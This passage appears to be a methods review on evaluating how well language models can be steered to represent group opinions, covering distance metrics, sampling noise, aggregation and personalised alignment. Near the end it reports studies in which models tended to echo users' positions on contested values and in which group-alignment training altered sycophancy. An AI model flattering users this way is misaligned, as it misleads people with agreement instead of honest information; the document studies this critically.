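Stated estimates have probably improved since then. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, asked for estimates of how the public and six groups answered 59 economic questions from Pew. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were on average 0.142 from the real answers, which is 48% better than a uniform guess. The best model in the 2024 benchmark was 38% better than a uniform guess, though on different questions.

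The gap between stating a group's opinions and expressing them as its members remains, at least in the open-weight models that the researchers could test both ways. They interviewed simulated members of each group without showing them the answer options, and a second model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. Olmo 3.1 32B, an instruction-tuned model, was 0.185 from the groups' actual answers when it stated percentages and 0.427 when it answered as their members, which was farther than a uniform guess (0.271).

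Base models did better in the interviews, with distances of 0.248 to 0.274. They also reproduced more faithfully which groups resemble each other. However, they shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the instruction-tuned models roughly doubled those differences. Companies don't release the base versions of their strongest models, so outsiders can't check whether the same pattern holds for those models.

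Training a model on records of human behaviour may make its simulated answers more accurate than its stated estimates. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which covers nine tasks from behavioural science, general-purpose models tended to be more accurate when they stated a distribution than when they simulated answers that were then added up. Centaur-70B, a model trained on behavioural data, ranked second when researchers added up its simulated answers and last when they asked it for the distribution.

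A good stated estimate can also be a poor guide to how the model behaves. When *Speak vs. Know* steered three models toward countries in the World Values Survey, the most likely answer in the stated distribution differed from the answer with the highest token probability on 37% of questions. A user who asks for one answer may therefore get one that is not the most likely in the stated distribution.

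Another reason for caution is that an uninformative guess scores well wherever opinion is evenly divided. In the study, OLMo's stated distribution without steering matched only one of 66 countries and regions better than Mongolia, although the model has seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, and so were the model's estimates. Researchers should therefore report the score of a uniform guess next to the model's score for every group.

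*Speak vs. Know* proposes a weighted average of the two distributions. Across six models and three datasets, this raised agreement with the model's actual top answer from 72% to 96% of questions and increased the distance from people's answers from 0.288 to 0.338. Averaging describes the model better but doesn't change how it answers. To change the answers people get, Meister and colleagues suggest having the model state the distribution and letting an ordinary random-number program draw from it.

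How to measure steerability depends on what the claim is for. A pollster who wants to know roughly what Republicans think can use the model's stated estimates. If a user will talk with a simulated Republican, the evidence has to come from what the model writes in that role.

### How far a prompt can move a model

In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for steering by prompt, using statements that express a trait or its opposite. To make a model more conscientious, for example, the prompt might list the principle that it is important to do a thorough job. They then asked the model whether it would say other statements, such as "I take a haphazard approach to tasks", and scored its yes-or-no answers.

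Their index resembles the gain above, but its target is an imaginary model that gives every answer in the chosen direction:

index = [W(default, extreme) − W(steered, extreme)] ÷ W(one extreme, the opposite extreme)

W is the Wasserstein distance. If we simplify the model's behaviour to a share of "yes" answers, the steered model in the 70–30 example scores (0.5 − 0) ÷ 1 = 0.5, the highest score possible from its default. A model that moved to exactly 70% would score only 0.2. The index measures responsiveness, so it rewards the overshoot that made the first model less faithful. That is reasonable if someone wants the most conscientious model possible, but the score can't show that a model represents conscientious people.

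The six small models tested were usually easier to move away from a trait than toward it. With one steering statement, Llama 3 8B scored 0.22 on average when steered toward a trait and 0.56 when steered away from it. Its default behavior may explain part of this gap, because a model that already gives agreeable answers 80% of the time can become at most 20 points more agreeable but up to 80 points less. More advanced models generally moved further and needed fewer statements.

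Training a model as an assistant seems to make it harder to steer by example. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that current instruction-tuned models adapt poorly to examples in the prompt. In all ten comparisons for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, the instruction-tuned version was also less well *calibrated* than the base model, meaning that its stated confidence matched how often it was right less closely.

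The paper's own training method mostly restored what the base models could do. On new multiple-choice tasks, its models were as accurate as the base models in ten comparisons, more accurate in three and less accurate in two. They also had the best calibration of the three versions in nine of 15 cases. So some of the resistance to steering comes from how developers train assistants, and developers could reduce it.

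### What else changes

A single score for how well an output matches a target can hide changes that nobody requested. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, separate the error into *miscalibration*, which is too much or too little change in the requested direction, and *side effects*, which are changes in other directions. They tested this on text rewriting, where a program can measure reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

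Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.4 harder to read but no more formal, and the model raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.4. The miscalibration is (0.4 − 0.3) ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. The change has a length of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the side effect is the 0.4 rise in formality, so the side-effect score is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The total error is the distance between the requested text and the model's text, √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.41.

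Real models did about as badly as this example. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the fewest side effects of the models tested, had a median side-effect score of 0.72 and a median total error of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for random changes. Larger models came closer to making the requested change, but their side effects hardly decreased. Telling a model not to change anything else didn't solve the problem.

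Models were also less accurate on some combinations than others. Llama's error was 0.40 when a request changed difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.54 when it changed them in opposite directions. Difficult texts are usually formal, and the model tended to change both together. Models had similar trouble writing for a liberal who wants more military spending, where they also carried over an association that didn't apply to the target.

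Reinforcement learning that rewarded a small Llama model for landing close to the goal reduced its average error from 0.30 to 0.12 on a simpler version of the task. The side-effect score stayed about the same, at 0.15 before and 0.16 after. But before training, the model had copied the original text unchanged in 13% of cases, which avoids every side effect but makes none of the requested change. When the researchers rewarded only the absence of side effects, the side-effect score fell to 0.03 and miscalibration rose from 0.99 to 1.46. A model can easily achieve specificity by not steering at all, so specificity means little without a figure for the requested change.

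Side effects are harder to define when the target is a group of people. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers about economics also moved its answers on criminal justice to the right. If we know the target group's views on criminal justice, we can compare the model's answers with them, and specificity becomes fidelity on another topic. Otherwise, we can't tell whether the change was a mistake. The clearest tests measure things that should stay the same for any target, such as the answer to 17 × 6 or how readily the model gives in to a user who is wrong.

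*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* proposes reporting these other changes alongside the gain for each group. It also points out that comparing a trained model with the original can't show whether the group label caused a change, because any further training might have had the same effect. Training another copy on the answers of people grouped at random would help to separate the effect of the label from the effect of further training.

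### Whether the result survives rewording

Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested how much a persona's answers depend on details of the experiment. They gave five small models 41 personas, including "a lawyer", "a Republican" and "a religious person", and about 5,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. Each persona answered in 48 settings, which combined four ways of wording the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures. (The *temperature* controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words.)

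Average scores can look stable while individual answers change. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy differed by an average of only about one percentage point between two settings. Yet of the questions a persona got right in at least one setting, 58% were wrong in at least one other. This is a strict test, since even a question the model gets right 99% of the time has only a 62% chance of being right in all 48 independent attempts. But the best and worst personas also differed between a stable setting and an unstable one.

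The wording of the question mattered more than the temperature or the wording of the persona. The kind of persona the model received made little difference to how stable it was.

These questions have correct answers, and an identity such as "a Republican" shouldn't affect how well a model does arithmetic. The study therefore shows that persona experiments can be unstable, but it doesn't measure how unstable a model's simulated opinions are. Larger models were mostly more stable, and the study didn't test any above 14 billion parameters.

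For opinions, a researcher could calculate the gain separately for several reasonable wordings. Gains of 0.15, 0.05 and −0.08 average 0.04, but someone who used the last wording would make the model worse. Reporting only the best of the three would be even more misleading than reporting the average. Researchers who want to choose a wording should do so on one set of questions and measure the gain on another.

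### Fidelity where no survey answer exists

Most people use chatbots to get text, and there is no data on how often a given group, such as Texan farmers, would write a particular paragraph. The simplest solution is to collect short, open-ended answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses 8,714 question-answer pairs from a Family Feud dataset. In one example, 49 of 100 respondents answered "magazines", 43 "newspapers" and four "road signs". Because the human frequencies are known, researchers can compare a model's answers with them in the usual way.

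A person or model must first sort longer answers into categories, as the second model did in Grief-Albert and colleagues' interviews. Its decisions agreed only moderately well with an expert's (0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the measured distance may come from sorting errors. Miehling and colleagues note that a judging model adds its own biases, while forcing a yes or no may not show how the tested model behaves in free text.

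The choice of categories also limits which errors we can find. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 35 oppose a congestion charge because it hurts poor drivers, 35 oppose it because they dislike the cameras, and 30 support it. A model writes 70 essays against the charge, all about cameras, and 30 in favour. If we record only positions for or against the charge, the distance is 0, but if we also record the reasons, it is 0.35. Merging categories can never increase the distance, so a small distance on coarse categories doesn't rule out large differences in what the texts say.

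Another approach is to give people a goal and see whether they can reach it. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025), users had five attempts to get a model to turn one headline into another without using the target headline's words in their prompts. Human raters then judged whether the final version was closer to the target than the first. The models were hard to steer even when users corrected them at each step. This method needs no survey, but it measures whether a user can get a particular text, not whether the model represents a group.

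Some targets have no frequencies. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a model that discusses car-free streets on the condition that it prioritises access for people with limited mobility. Fidelity here means explaining this priority and following it consistently. People who hold the priority are the natural judges, and they could compare the model's text with a real advocate's without knowing which is which. Any disagreement among them about which text is better is also worth reporting.

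### Matching answers and matching reasons

As with the Illinois bill, a model can match a group's percentages for and against without reflecting the reasons behind them.

*Beyond the Mean* (2026) provides some evidence that this can happen. It compared simulated survey respondents with real ones on a measure of discernment, and checked whether 12 personal characteristics predicted discernment in the same way in both. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best simulator scored 0.85 for the whole sample but 0.40 among conservatives and 0.69 among the oldest people. The subgroups were small, so the paper treats the differences as suggestive. Even a high score wouldn't settle the question, because the characteristics that predict an answer aren't reasons for it.

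Asking the model to explain its answer isn't enough, because it can write a plausible explanation whether or not the considerations in it affected the answer. A better test is to change the facts. If the council exempts poor drivers from the congestion charge, the 35 people who objected on their behalf may switch sides, raising support from 30% to 65%. A model whose opposition is all about cameras would stay at 30%, so its distance from the group would rise from 0 to 0.35. This tests whether the model's answers respond to the same facts as the group's, without requiring us to decide whether a language model can have reasons in the way a person does.

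None of this matters for reproducing an existing poll, but it does when someone uses a model to represent people on a question they haven't yet answered, because there are no percentages to copy. To prepare for such cases, researchers can ask people several versions of a question, each with one relevant fact changed, and check whether the steered model's answers shift when people's answers do.

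## Testing steerability across a varied population

To call a model steerable toward a varied population, researchers have to combine its results for many groups, and the order of the steps affects the score. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model swaps the answers of two equally sized groups. The distance between the model's answers and the groups' own is 0 if we pool the groups before measuring it, but 0.6 if we measure each group separately and then average. Pooling hides the errors because they are in opposite directions and cancel, which distances can't do because they are never negative.

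### Averages over people, averages over groups and the worst group

When groups differ in size, two reasonable averages can favour different methods. A survey of 1,000 people, for example, might include 900 who speak the country's majority language at home and 100 who speak a minority language.

| Distance from the real answers | Method 1 | Method 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority-language speakers (900) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
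| Minority-language speakers (100) | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Average weighted by people | 0.085 | 0.105 |
| Average with equal weight for each group | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| Worst group | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The average weighted by group size measures how badly the model represents the group of a randomly chosen respondent. It supports a claim about the population as a whole, but a method can do well on it while failing the minority almost completely.

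An average that weights groups equally describes the typical group on a particular list, so it depends on how the list's author divided the population. If an analyst split the majority into nine regions of 100 people, and each method were equally far from all nine, Method 1 would win by 0.085 to 0.105, even though nobody's answers had changed.

The worst-group score sets an upper limit on the model's distance from any group on the list, but it doesn't show whether the other groups are nearly as far away or almost perfectly represented. Wu and Bodhwani recommend choosing the aggregation rule that fits the claim. Many lists contain overlapping groups, such as women and Catholics, so an average over such a list counts a Catholic woman twice.

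### The noise in a small group

A group's recorded answers are only a sample of its members' opinions, so even a perfect model will seem to be wrong. Take four people from a group that is evenly split on a question. The chance that they divide two against two is 6/16, the chance of three against one is 8/16, and the chance that all four agree is 2/16. A model that correctly says 50% is then 0, 0.25 or 0.5 from the recorded answers, which averages out at

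(6 × 0 + 8 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 16 = 0.19

For n respondents the average is roughly 0.4 ÷ √n.

| Respondents in the group | Apparent distance of a perfect model |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 0.02 |

These figures are for two options. With five equally popular options, 25 respondents put a perfect model about 0.16 away.

Asking more questions doesn't help, because each chance difference adds to the average distance whatever its direction. Over a thousand evenly split questions, a perfect model would still score about 0.08 with 25 respondents. Small groups therefore look worse represented than large ones even when the model represents both equally well. The worst-group score is distorted most, because it selects for large chance differences. With 20 groups of 25 people and one evenly split question, a perfect model's worst group would appear 0.21 off on average.

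Noise can also make steering look less successful than it was. If steering takes a model from a true distance of 0.2 to a perfect match, the distance measured with a survey of 25 people will fall, on average, from 0.20 to 0.08. The measured gain is 0.12, a little over half the real one.

One way to estimate the noise is to split a group's respondents into two random halves and measure the distance between them. On a yes-or-no question, this distance is about twice that between a perfect model and the full set of respondents, because each half is smaller and both have sampling error.

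### How many respondents an improvement needs

The number of people needed to show that steering helped depends less on the size of the gain than one might expect. Take a yes-or-no question and call the midpoint between the model's default share of "yes" and its steered share m. The steered model is closer to the group exactly when the group's true share, p, is on the steered side of m. The survey therefore has to be accurate enough to rule out m. Its 95% margin of error with n respondents is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), which must be smaller than the gap between p and m. Rearranging gives

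n > 3.84 × p(1 − p) ÷ (p − m)²

Here are two models that each get 0.05 closer to an evenly split group.

| Default | Steered | Midpoint | Respondents needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 85% | 87.5% | About 7 |
| 60% | 45% | 52.5% | About 1,540 |

The first model is so far off that almost any sample would show that it moved in the right direction. The formula is rough for samples this small, but 20 people would be plenty. The second model overshot, so it improved only if the group's true share is below 52.5%, which takes a large survey to establish. Even a survey of 1,540 people would detect the improvement only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about twice as many people. The same formula can be used to compare two steering methods, with one method in place of the default.

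GPT-6-sol's small gain for older Koreans is of the first kind. The human figure is 81%, and the midpoint between the model's default and steered answers is 98%. If the model's percentages are accurate, about 20 respondents would be enough to rule out that midpoint.

Averaging the gain over many questions reduces the number of people needed, but by less than the number of answers suggests. The same people answer every question, so a sample that is unusually conservative will be so across the questions. Researchers can allow for this by drawing respondents at random with replacement, keeping each person's answers together, and recalculating the average gain for each new sample.

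### Opinions that go together

All these scores treat each question separately, but a perspective is a pattern of judgments across questions. For example, half the residents of a town might want lower taxes and fewer public services, while the other half want higher taxes and more services. If a model simulating them picks "lower taxes" half the time and, independently, "fewer services" half the time, its distance is 0 on both questions. But a quarter of its simulated residents will want lower taxes and more services, and another quarter will want higher taxes and fewer services, though nobody in the town supports either combination. If we treat each pair of answers as a single answer, the distance is 0.5.

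*Beyond Marginal Distributions* tested whether two ways of steering Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, preserve such connections. It used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, liberals and conservatives. One method was to tell the model to answer as a member of the group. The other was OpinionGPT, which gives the model a separate add-on for each group, fine-tuned on posts from Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman. Each steered version of the model answered every question 500 times.

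On single questions, fine-tuning worked better than persona prompts. Compared with no steering, fine-tuning moved the model closer to all ten groups, while persona prompts moved it closer to nine and further from liberals. The model's average distance from the groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.198 with fine-tuning and 0.219 with persona prompts. Persona prompts also reduced the variety of answers, and on 6 to 17 questions per group the model gave the same answer all 500 times. Fine-tuning, by contrast, often produced more disagreement than the real groups have.

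To measure the connections between questions, the researchers took each group's average answer to each of the 175 questions whose options form a scale. This gave every question ten averages, one per group. The correlation between two questions is high if the groups that score high on one also score high on the other. The researchers calculated these correlations for people and for each method, and measured how well each method's correlations matched those for people. They repeated this after merging the questions into 12 topics.

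| Compared with the human correlations | Match, single questions | Match, topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human averages shuffled among the groups | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Persona prompts | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| One half of the human respondents against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

This reversed the ranking and put persona prompts ahead, but both methods did poorly. A match of 0.16 means that the model's correlations account for under 3% of the variation in the human ones. Fine-tuning still matched the size of the correlations slightly better on single questions. The researchers suggest that separate add-ons may diverge while persona prompts all draw on one model, which is plausible but untested. The results also don't show that fine-tuning in general damages these connections, since OpinionGPT learned from Reddit posts, not survey answers.

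The correlations also connect the averages of ten overlapping groups, not the answers of individuals, so they are narrower than the example of the town's taxes and services. Countries with more religious people might also have more people who want a strong leader, even if religious people within each country want one no more than their neighbours do. The study couldn't test connections within individuals because it sampled every question separately, so no simulated person answered two questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* proposes having each simulated person complete the whole questionnaire with their earlier answers in view, which would allow the same comparison across people. This would be a better test of a perspective, and would also be relevant to opinion clusters, which are groups of people with similar patterns of answers.

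### Groups the model was not trained on

A population contains more combinations of attributes than anyone can train a model on, so it matters whether training on some groups helps with others. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, using the World Values Survey's 2,012 respondents in Singapore. They defined 98 groups by one or two of sex, age, ethnicity and religion, each with at least 30 respondents. They fine-tuned seven small open models to give each of 50 groups' most common answer to 214 questions. They then tested the models on the other 48 groups, which were defined by pairings that were not in the training data, such as ethnicity with religion.

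Average accuracy on the new groups rose from 45.0% to 62.4%. The best model reached 72.0%, compared with 57.4% for GPT-4.1 without this training. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models learned to compose a persona from its parts rather than just memorising labels.

Overlap between the training and test groups is a simpler explanation for much of this. Of the 525 Buddhists in the survey, 517 are Chinese. "Buddhist" was a training group and "Chinese Buddhist" a test group, so the model had already been trained on the answers of almost exactly the same people. Likewise, 109 of the 111 Hindus are Indian, and 227 of the 236 Malays are Muslim. The test also reused the training questions. On 49 of the 214, every group has the same most common answer, which a model can learn while ignoring the persona. The main results don't include a model trained with no persona or with shuffled personas,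 which would show how much of the 17-point gain depends on who the persona is.

The gain hardly carried over to free-text answers. When a judging model compared how well the models and GPT-4.1 expressed the group's values, the models' win rate was only 2.2 percentage points higher after the training than before, and several of the individual changes were not statistically significant.

Tan and colleagues also asked whether the training helped all groups equally. Before training, the models did better with young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. Afterwards, the gap between the best and worst groups was narrower when measured by accuracy but wider when measured by average error, which also counts how far a wrong answer is from the right one. They take this to suggest that training can make disparities worse. But they measured the gap relative to the best accuracy or the largest error,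 and both change when the model improves. The figures for age and ethnic groups, averaged over the seven models, show how much this affects the result.

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, worst and best group | 38.1% and 48.9% | 55.2% and 67.7% |
| Gap in percentage points | 10.8 | 12.5 |
| Gap as a share of the best accuracy | 22% | 18% |
| Error, worst and best group | 0.313 and 0.232 | 0.215 and 0.145 |
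| Gap in error | 0.081 | 0.070 |
| Gap as a share of the largest error | 26% | 33% |

In absolute terms, the accuracy gap grew and the error gap shrank, which reverses both conclusions here. Every group gained a great deal, but we can't judge whether the training was fair until we decide which gap matters. Publishing each group's scores, as Tan and colleagues do, lets readers calculate either gap.

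After training, Malays aged 55 to 64, a group with 46 respondents, had both the lowest accuracy and the largest error. If 52% of everyone in such a group favoured one of two answers, a sample of 46 would show a majority for the other about a third of the time. Tan and colleagues argue against attributing such results to small samples by showing that the winning answer's margin is unrelated to group size. But the same margin is much less reliable among 46 people than among 500.

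### Do groups stay as far apart as they really are?

Another possible test of steerability is whether groups that disagree strongly in real life also disagree strongly in simulation. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between pairs of groups, first among people and then among simulated members, and correlated the two sets of distances. The comparison covered opinions in OpinionQA, moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and ratings of how attractive websites look.

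A faithful model would have a correlation close to 1. The highest correlation was 0.30, for a small base model on OpinionQA, and the lowest was −0.37, for GPT-4o on the websites. Most correlations were weak or negative, so the models were bad at identifying which groups were furthest apart.

This result is hard to interpret because of how the researchers chose the pairs. They compared all groups defined by up to four attributes, ranked the pairs by how strongly their recorded answers disagreed, and tested the pairs at the top. They don't mention a minimum group size for this step. Two samples of four people from the same evenly split population will be 0.27 apart on average, so a search for the largest disagreements tends to find the smallest groups. A model could then fail the test because the recorded disagreement was due to chance. Choosing only strongly divergent pairs also leaves less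 variation in the human distances, which lowers the correlation even for a good model. A better test would choose pairs using half of each group's respondents and measure their distance using the other half.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that the models' activations for different personas became more alike as the descriptions grew more detailed. In one Qwen model, the average distance between them fell from 14.4 with age and gender alone to 5.9 with education, decision style and background added. The drop was smaller in the base version.

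As Chae and colleagues' simulated countries showed, a good fit for each group doesn't guarantee realistic distances between groups, so both are worth testing.

### Judging a method on its own groups

Researchers can't discover what a grouping leaves out if they form the groups, steer a model toward them and then score it on the same groups. Among the 100 residents who disagreed about closing a street and adding buses, one method steers by age and the other by views on the closure, and each model reproduces its own groups' percentages perfectly.

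To score the age method on the supporters' cluster, we have the model answer once for each of the cluster's 50 members, 30 times as an older person and 20 times as a younger one. This gives 30 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.4 = 26 answers in favour, or 52%. All 50 real members are in favour, so the distance is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. We calculate the other cells the same way.

| Question and method | Distance from age groups | Distance from opinion clusters |
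| --- | --- | --- |
| Closure, steered by age | 0 | 0.48 |
| Closure, steered by cluster | 0 | 0 |
| Buses, steered by age | 0 | 0 |
| Buses, steered by cluster | 0.34 | 0 |

Scoring each method only on its own groups would give four zeros and make both methods look perfect. The 0.48 and the 0.34 show what each method misses. The cluster method's success on the closure is circular in a second way, because people's views on the closure determined their clusters, so only the buses really test that method.

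### A crossed test

A fair test of steerability would therefore steer one version of a model by attributes and another by clusters, and score both versions on both kinds of group. It should also score them on individuals, using the −log penalty rather than accuracy, because accuracy rewards a model for treating every group as unanimous.

Researchers would first split the respondents into two halves, one for forming the clusters and training the models and the other only for testing. They would also split the questions into three sets, one for forming the clusters and assigning new people to them, one for training, and one for testing. The test set should cover whole topics that are absent from the other two sets, because a question about background checks for gun buyers is too similar to one about gun registration to count as new. Both methods should receive the same amount of information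 about each person.

Two controls would show where any improvement comes from. The first is a model with the same training but no persona. The second uses *shuffled labels*. Researchers give each person's whole profile to someone else at random, so the answers of a 70-year-old Buddhist might carry the label of a 25-year-old Protestant. They shuffle cluster membership the same way. The groups keep their sizes, and the model can still learn which answers are common, but the labels no longer carry information about the people who gave the answers. If real labels do no better than several rounds of shuffled ones, the model hasn't learned anything useful about the groups.

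The test also needs questions on which the groups agree. A model that exaggerates differences can score well on divisive questions, where large gaps are often correct, but it will show gaps where none exist. Researchers should look for questions on which the groups' full distributions of answers differ no more than chance would produce, and confirm the agreement among the test respondents. A shared majority answer isn't enough, because 51% of one group and 95% of another can favour the same option.

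The test would benefit from a grouping that neither method used, such as region or home ownership. If a method brings the model closer to both homeowners and tenants without data on home ownership, it has probably captured something about the population beyond its own categories.

The pattern of results would determine what the researchers can claim.

| Result | What it supports |
| --- | --- |
| Steering beats the untrained model but not shuffled labels | The model learned about the survey, not the groups |
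| Steering helps only on the method's own groups | The model reproduces those categories and misses other disagreement |
| Steering helps only on familiar questions | The method can fill gaps in an existing survey |
| Steering helps with groups but not individuals | The method can estimate group percentages but not speak for a particular user |
| Steering helps on both kinds of group and on individuals, with new people and new questions | The model is steerable toward this population on topics like those in the test |

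A survey of 3,000 respondents would be large enough for a test like this. It would leave 1,500 respondents for testing, or 250 for each of six equal-sized clusters. A perfect model would then appear only about 0.025 off on an evenly split question. Small demographic combinations would still be too noisy to score separately, and researchers should say so instead of reporting a score.

### What a claim of steerability should report

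Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum reporting standard. For every result, researchers should state the aim, the human reference group and the measure that tests the claim. They should also describe how they sampled the group, how they collected its members' judgments, which options those people chose from, and how they extracted the model's answers. Conclusions about subgroups should come with group sizes and uncertainty.

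This standard would prevent many of the problems above, but readers also need something to compare the score with. An adequate claim might read, with invented numbers: "After training on demographic personas, the model's sampled answers to 100 new questions were 0.12 from those of 1,500 new respondents, averaged over people. The distance was 0.20 before training and 0.17 after training with shuffled personas. A perfect model would have scored about 0.03. Of the 12 groups, people under 30 had the largest distance, at 0.19 (210 respondents, 95% interval 0.16 to 0.22)."

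A reader can work out from these four sentences that 0.03 of the 0.08 gain came from training unrelated to the labels, and that young people remain badly represented. The full report should add scores for every group, for groups the method didn't use, and for individuals, along with results on questions where groups agree. If the claim is about perspectives rather than single answers, the report should also include the correlations between questions.

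A steerability test should also list any answers that the model never gives, because a small distance between the model's answers and the group's can hide them. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers while the model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, but one in ten people in the group holds a view that the model never expresses.

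## Which perspectives should count, and how much

Suppose a model passes every test so far and can answer as any age group or opinion cluster in a town, and as most individual residents. The council puts it on its website, and someone asks whether the street should close to cars. The model could give the view this person probably holds, the view most residents hold, or the view of the people who would lose most from the closure, and it could do each equally well. Better prediction and steering give the council more options, but the council still needs some other basis for choosing among them.

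Wu and Bodhwani likewise separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. How it should act depends largely on what people use it for, and three uses need different rules.

*Estimating public opinion* has a correct answer. If 50 of 100 residents support the closure, the model should estimate 50%. Each resident counts once, including those whose views the council thinks foolish.

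*Answering one user* makes that user the main judge of whether the answer helped, though not of whether it is true.

When a language model gives everyone the same public answer, such as a paragraph on a council's website or a decision to remove a forum comment, it affects people who would have preferred a different one. Using a model this way requires a rule for combining views and a reason why the people who lose out should accept the result.

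The standard can also come from the model's job instead of anyone's preferences. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that a model working as a tutor should follow the professional ethics of teaching, and one working as a mediator should be fair and impartial. People's preferences then help to work out what the job requires, but the model doesn't aim to match them, since a mediator who sides with the majority does the job badly even if the majority approves.

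### The proposal to align models to individuals

If every way of grouping people misrepresents some of them, perhaps models should ignore groups and learn what each person wants. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, makes the case in roughly these steps:

1. No way of combining people's preferences into a single reward is neutral.
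2. Combining them serves people with unusual preferences badly.
3. Personalised models can serve those people better without making anyone else worse off.
4. Such models are affordable, and their risks are manageable.
5. Therefore, models should learn individual preferences instead of aggregated ones.

Gârbacea bases her claim about neutrality on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of attractive conditions, such as that no single person dictates the result. She accepts that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over to reward models and uses it only as motivation. Her weaker claim, that every method builds in a value choice, is correct, but it applies equally to the limits on personalisation that she wants all users to share. It is a reason to make the choice openly, but it doesn't show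 that anyone can avoid choosing.

The claim about unusual preferences is familiar from variational preference learning, since a model trained on pooled choices can give everyone the style that most people prefer. But Gârbacea also writes that aggregated models satisfy everyone partly and nobody fully, which can't be true when the majority gets its way. Both outcomes are possible, and the minority doesn't get what it wants in either. A model can give answers of an average length that nobody wanted, whereas a choice between two positions usually goes to the majority.

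Some evidence suggests that no single model suits everyone. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, and rated up to four models' replies to each opening message. Among US participants, even the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it was among the options. This doesn't prove that people's tastes differ much, because even if everyone had the same taste, a model whose replies varied in quality would often lose.

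The claim that nobody would be worse off is plausible for tone, length and technical depth. Gârbacea reports that personalised models do 15–30% better than others on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised tasks. The claim is much less plausible for public questions. If a man's assistant only confirms what he already believes about the street closure, his vote still affects his neighbours. Gârbacea warns that personalised systems could erode the common knowledge that public debate needs. She adds that aggregation also has a drawback, citing a study in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

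Cost is no longer a strong objection to personalizing models. According to Gârbacea, one system serves thousands of small personal add-ons to a model from a single graphics processor. To manage the risks, she proposes "bounded personalization", which sorts behaviour into three categories.

| Rule | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Personalise | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Personalise only with safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable people |
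| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms third parties |

Most contested questions belong in the middle row. Its safeguards include telling users what the system has inferred about them and letting them correct it. This is good advice, but it doesn't settle what the model should say about abortion. Someone also has to decide where one row ends and the next begins. Gârbacea wants transparent deliberation that people can challenge, so her proposal still needs a collective decision about the limits, though not about the answers.

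### New users, flattery and shared answers

An individual approach helps new users least, because the model has few or none of their answers to learn from. Gârbacea mentions this "cold-start" problem only in passing, as an engineering challenge. But the model's responses in a first conversation still depend on what it has learned from other people. Variational preference learning makes this explicit by starting every user from the same default. A person who uses a chatbot once, without an account, never gets beyond that default, so someone still has to choose whose views it reflects.

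A model that learns which answers please a user may also learn to agree with that user. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, ran a small test of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, on prompts about contested values. Both tended to follow the user's position and were poor at what the paper calls repair, which means changing position for a good reason rather than because the user pushed.

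This distinction suggests a limit on personalisation. If a user cares about disabled access, a model can reasonably start with what the closure would mean for people who can't walk far. It shouldn't tell her that traffic would fall by 30% and tell her neighbour that it would fall by 5%. An auditor can check this by asking the same question with two opposed user profiles and comparing the factual claims in the answers.

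*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* found that training models to align with a demographic group also changed their sycophantic behaviour on unrelated prompts that contained no demographic information, and that the change depended on the group.

Some answers can't be tailored to each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) mentions programs that inform organ exchanges and food donation. If two patients need the same kidney, it doesn't help to tell each of them that they should have it.

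### Attributes for auditing, answers for prediction

A mixed proposal uses each definition where it works best. The system would predict what people think from their own answers, using learned vectors or clusters, and auditors would check its errors by age, race, religion and party.

Suppose a system predicts 75% of people's answers correctly. An audit finds it gets 77% right for people who speak the majority language at home and 57% for the 10% who don't. If the minority-language speakers are spread across all the opinion clusters, a report on each cluster's accuracy would probably not show this gap. The developer could respond by collecting more answers from minority-language speakers, or by asking questions that matter more to them.

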